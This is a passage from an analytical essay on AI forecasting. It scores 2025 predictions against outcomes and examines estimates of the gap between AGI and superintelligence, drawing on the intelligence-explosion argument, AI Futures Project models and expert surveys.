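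Timing explains much of the rest. jessicata scored predictions as 2025 ended, while Todd's 18 months ran to October 2026 and included the leap in mathematics. For example, the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. jessicata correctly marked the prediction false. But according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although confirming the result could take several years. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, their median date for an achievement of this kind was about 2054. If the solution holds up, McLaughlin was wrong by around nine months and the researchers by nearly three decades, but a true-or-false score at the end of 2025 would have favored the researchers.

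Todd finds the same pattern among the heads of AI companies. When they said something would happen within six months, it generally took six to eighteen. Their predictions were too inaccurate for planning the next quarter, but very good by the standards of AGI forecasts, which differ by decades.

How accurate Marcus looks depends on which question he is judged on. He was right about the limits of AI in 2025 but badly wrong about what it would do next. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict anything like the progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

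Epoch AI's review helps reconcile the other two because it covers a group that already expected rapid progress. It scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about 2025, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
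| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, apart from one large underestimate, so a single year of results gave them little reason to change their AGI dates. The results also didn't show whose date was right, because those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

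The case for earlier dates was much stronger for groups that kept underestimating AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, where the actual scores were at the extreme end of what they had thought possible. Hypermind's superforecasters missed by the most, and the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should suspect that they expect AI to advance too slowly and move their dates earlier, even if no single surprise would justify the change.

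The forecasts made just before ChatGPT are weaker evidence of whose dates were better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Many of the questions were about other subjects, such as bioweapons and renewable energy, so this result gives little reason to prefer the experts' AGI date of 2046 to the superforecasters' 2060.

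Following the trend is not always simple either. Todd says that AI progress sped up after 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could be sure it would stay fast. Todd's forecasts often fell between the old rate and the new one, but progress continued at the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On a test where scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every question may be much closer to passing than it looks.

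The economic evidence is mixed. Companies' spending on AI has grown much faster than almost anyone expected. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. That makes it hard to argue that AI is good only at tests. But by October 2026, AI still hadn't had a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd and most other forecasters had predicted this, so it isn't by itself evidence against an early AGI date, but it is a reason to doubt that impressive models mean AI will soon do most of the economy's work. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly institutions change, an AGI date based on what AI can do could be many years earlier than one based on the work it has taken over.

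## How long from AGI to superintelligence

Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2040 to 2030 might move their ASI forecast earlier by the same ten years, by more, or not at all. If they leave it unchanged, the expected gap between the two grows by ten years. The length of the gap depends largely on what happens once AI can do the work of the people who build it.

### Machines that design machines

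In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

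Good's machine is already superintelligent when this loop starts, so his argument, taken literally, leaves open how long it takes to get from AGI to ASI. Modern versions start the loop earlier, with AI that can match human AI researchers. This AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than the best of them, because a company could run many copies at once, each working faster than a person. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares a "superhuman coder" to a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, each sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. That is 900 times the programming labour, before counting the gain in skill.

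Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to take over AI research could set off a runaway loop of improvement even without additional computer chips. They interpret evidence on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms as suggesting that the returns could be high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

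Whether the loop runs away depends on whether each round is quicker than the last. Suppose AI doubles the speed of AI research, and this first doubling takes six months (an invented figure). If every later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take

6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 19 months.

If every later doubling takes 1.2 times as long, they take

6 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) / (1.2 − 1) ≈ 156 months, or 13 years.

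Both ratios are estimates from the AI Futures Project, which used roughly 0.7 in the model behind *AI 2027*. Its December 2025 model has 1.2 as the median case, counting only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Doublings got faster in 38% of that model's simulations. The newer model also includes growth in computing power, so its forecasts are quicker than the 13-year sum implies, but the example still shows how much forecasts depend on a ratio that nobody has measured well.

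### What could slow the loop down

A huge staff of AI researchers still has to test its ideas, and experiments compete with other work for scarce chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding therefore matters less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Research taste matters more, because a company that can't run more experiments can still choose better ones. The pace of the feedback loop then depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast good ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also considers diminishing returns to parallel labour (a thousand copies won't solve a problem a thousand times as fast) and the limit on how good software can get.

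Training a new model from scratch can also take months, and until it is done, the latest discoveries don't make the AI researchers any better. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so these steps could get shorter as the loop proceeds. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added retraining time to their forecasting model, which made its predicted path to superintelligence somewhat slower. One of them, Brendan Halstead, suspected there were other sequential steps that nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of the simulations he ruled out getting from an Automated Coder to expert-level AI in under six months.

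The transition from AGI to ASI could take much longer if software improvements run out before ASI, because further progress would then depend on building more chips, factories and power plants. But AI might also speed up the design and production of hardware. Halstead thinks that accounting for this would make a transition of more than five years quite unlikely.

Physical limits may delay the singularity more than they delay ASI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and the boom in robots and factories follows in 2028 and 2029. A Reddit user who put the singularity several years after ASI could have had a similar delay in mind.

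Most of these obstacles make a gap of weeks or a few months less likely. For the gap to last decades, the loop would have to stall and AI would have to be of little help in building more hardware. There is already some evidence of a weak loop. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's November 2026 report to mean that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't usefully contribute to AI research, but it doesn't show whether later doublings will be faster or slower.

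### Estimates from before and after ChatGPT

The main estimate from before ChatGPT comes from a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses (31%). They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the likelihood of superintelligence within two years and within 30 years of that point. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than the one in later surveys, requiring only that it perform most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They defined superintelligence as greatly surpassing every human in most professions.

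The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30. The groups differed a lot:

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

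The overall figure of 75% is higher than in three of the four groups. Attendees of the AGI conferences, who were committed to working on general AI, supplied over 40% of the responses and raised the overall figure. The most-cited authors typically gave only a 50% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of AGI. Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom say that they aimed to gauge opinion and that the results aren't well-founded predictions.

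Metaculus has two questions about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, both opened before ChatGPT's release. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks about the first superintelligent AI. Its median was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 in July 2025 and 32.6 that October. Barnett's earlier question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks about a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means an AI that only answers questions. Its median rose from 19.7 months in December 2024 to 22.4 in October 2025. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty. In November 2024, the middle half of the forecast on casens's question ran from one year to almost twelve years.

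The earliest of these readings comes from about two years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show the release's effect. An undated comment on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, a forum discussion about careers advice, may give an earlier figure. The commenter was puzzled that Metaculus put strong AGI in 2038, 11 years after weak AGI, but superintelligence only about ten months after "the first AGI". The 2038 date suggests that the comment was written in the months around ChatGPT's release, when the strong AGI forecast was falling from 2040 to 2031. If the ten months were counted from weak AGI, the expected gap has since grown, and forecasters at the time collectively expected superintelligence about a decade before strong AGI. Such an inconsistency can easily arise when different people answer separate questions that use different definitions.

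The AI Futures Project's estimates are easier to follow because the same few people made them. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, went from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By December 2025 the project's median was slower. Its new model gave a 38% chance of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence as quickly as the old model's median for the same step. Lifland's personal forecast started from a slightly lower milestone, an Automated Coder, and gave a 30% chance of superintelligence in under a year and 60% in under three.

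In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland put the median at two years, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. The retraining change in August then slightly lengthened the model's estimates. In November, Lifland and colleagues brought their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027. Their update also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gave superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone could keep the loop accelerating. Mowshowitz also expected ASI to follow soon after such a researcher, but put the chance of the researcher arriving in 2027 below 50%.

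In the December 2025 model, simulations that reach AGI earlier also tend to reach superintelligence sooner afterwards. Doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. AI that quickly gets good at research brings AGI forward and then shortens the time to superintelligence. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, because a later AGI would have far more computing power available, which could make the move to superintelligence extremely fast.

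These estimates don't establish that the expected gap has shrunk since ChatGPT. They start and finish at different points:

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI as good as a typical person in most professions | AI far better than everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| casens's question, October 2025 | Weak AGI, which passes a set of tests | First superintelligent AI | Median of 32.6 months |
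| Lifland, early 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Median of 2 years |

Lifland's gap is much shorter than the one the most-cited authors expected in 2013. The different starting points don't obviously explain this, because Lifland's gap starts at an Automated Coder, which should arrive before AGI and so make the gap longer. But the comparison is between a group of senior academics and one forecaster who has spent years studying rapid AI progress, so the difference may come from who was asked. Enthusiasts already expected a fairly quick climb in 2012, when the AGI conference group gave it a 90% chance of happening within 30 years. The like-for-like comparisons cover only the period after ChatGPT, and their results are mixed. The gap shrank on one Metaculus question and grew on the other, and the AI Futures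 Project's newer model had a longer median gap than its old one.

### Why the gap needs pairs of dates

It would be tempting to take each Reddit thread's median ASI date and subtract its median AGI date. This can give badly wrong answers. In this invented example, three people post both dates:

| Person | AGI | ASI | Personal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2026 | 2036 | 10 years |
| Ben | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
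| Cleo | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2030** | **2036** | **1 year** |

The median AGI and ASI dates are six years apart, but the median gap between each person's own two dates is one year. The median AGI date is Ben's and the median ASI date is Ana's, so subtracting them gives a six-year gap that none of the three expects.

The error can also create a false trend. Suppose that a year later Ben pushes both of his dates back, AGI to 2035 and ASI to 2036, while Ana and Cleo repeat their answers. The median AGI date is now 2035 and the median ASI date is still 2036. The difference between the medians has dropped from six years to one, although each person's own gap between AGI and ASI is unchanged.

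With means, the gap between the two dates matches the mean personal gap. In the first thread, the mean dates are 2032 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence, and the mean personal gap is also four years. But a few extreme answers can still distort a mean, so it is better to calculate the gap for each person who gives both dates and take the median. This method has to leave out people who give only an AGI date, so the analysis should include a count of them in case they differ from the rest.

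Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead within one person's forecast. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates were 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AI better than top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks, but Lifland's median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both stages have a small chance of taking very long, and a delay in either one pushes back the later date, so the two medians are further apart than the typical gap. The gap between two dates from one Reddit user may therefore overstate the wait that user thinks most likely.

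The forecast gap between AGI and superintelligence can change with the definition of AGI, even if expected progress stays the same. Someone might expect AI to do most paid work by 2030, match top experts at nearly everything by 2034, and become superintelligent in 2035. The gap is five years if AGI means doing most paid work, but only one year if it means matching top experts. If that person adopted the stricter definition between one year's thread and the next, they would seem to have become much more confident in an intelligence explosion.

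The AGI date would also move four years later while the ASI date stayed at 2035, so anyone doing such a count should check which date moved. ChatGPT could have had the opposite effect if it persuaded some people that a fairly modest system deserves to be called AGI. Their AGI dates would have moved earlier and their gaps would have widened, even if they still expected superintelligence in the same year as before.
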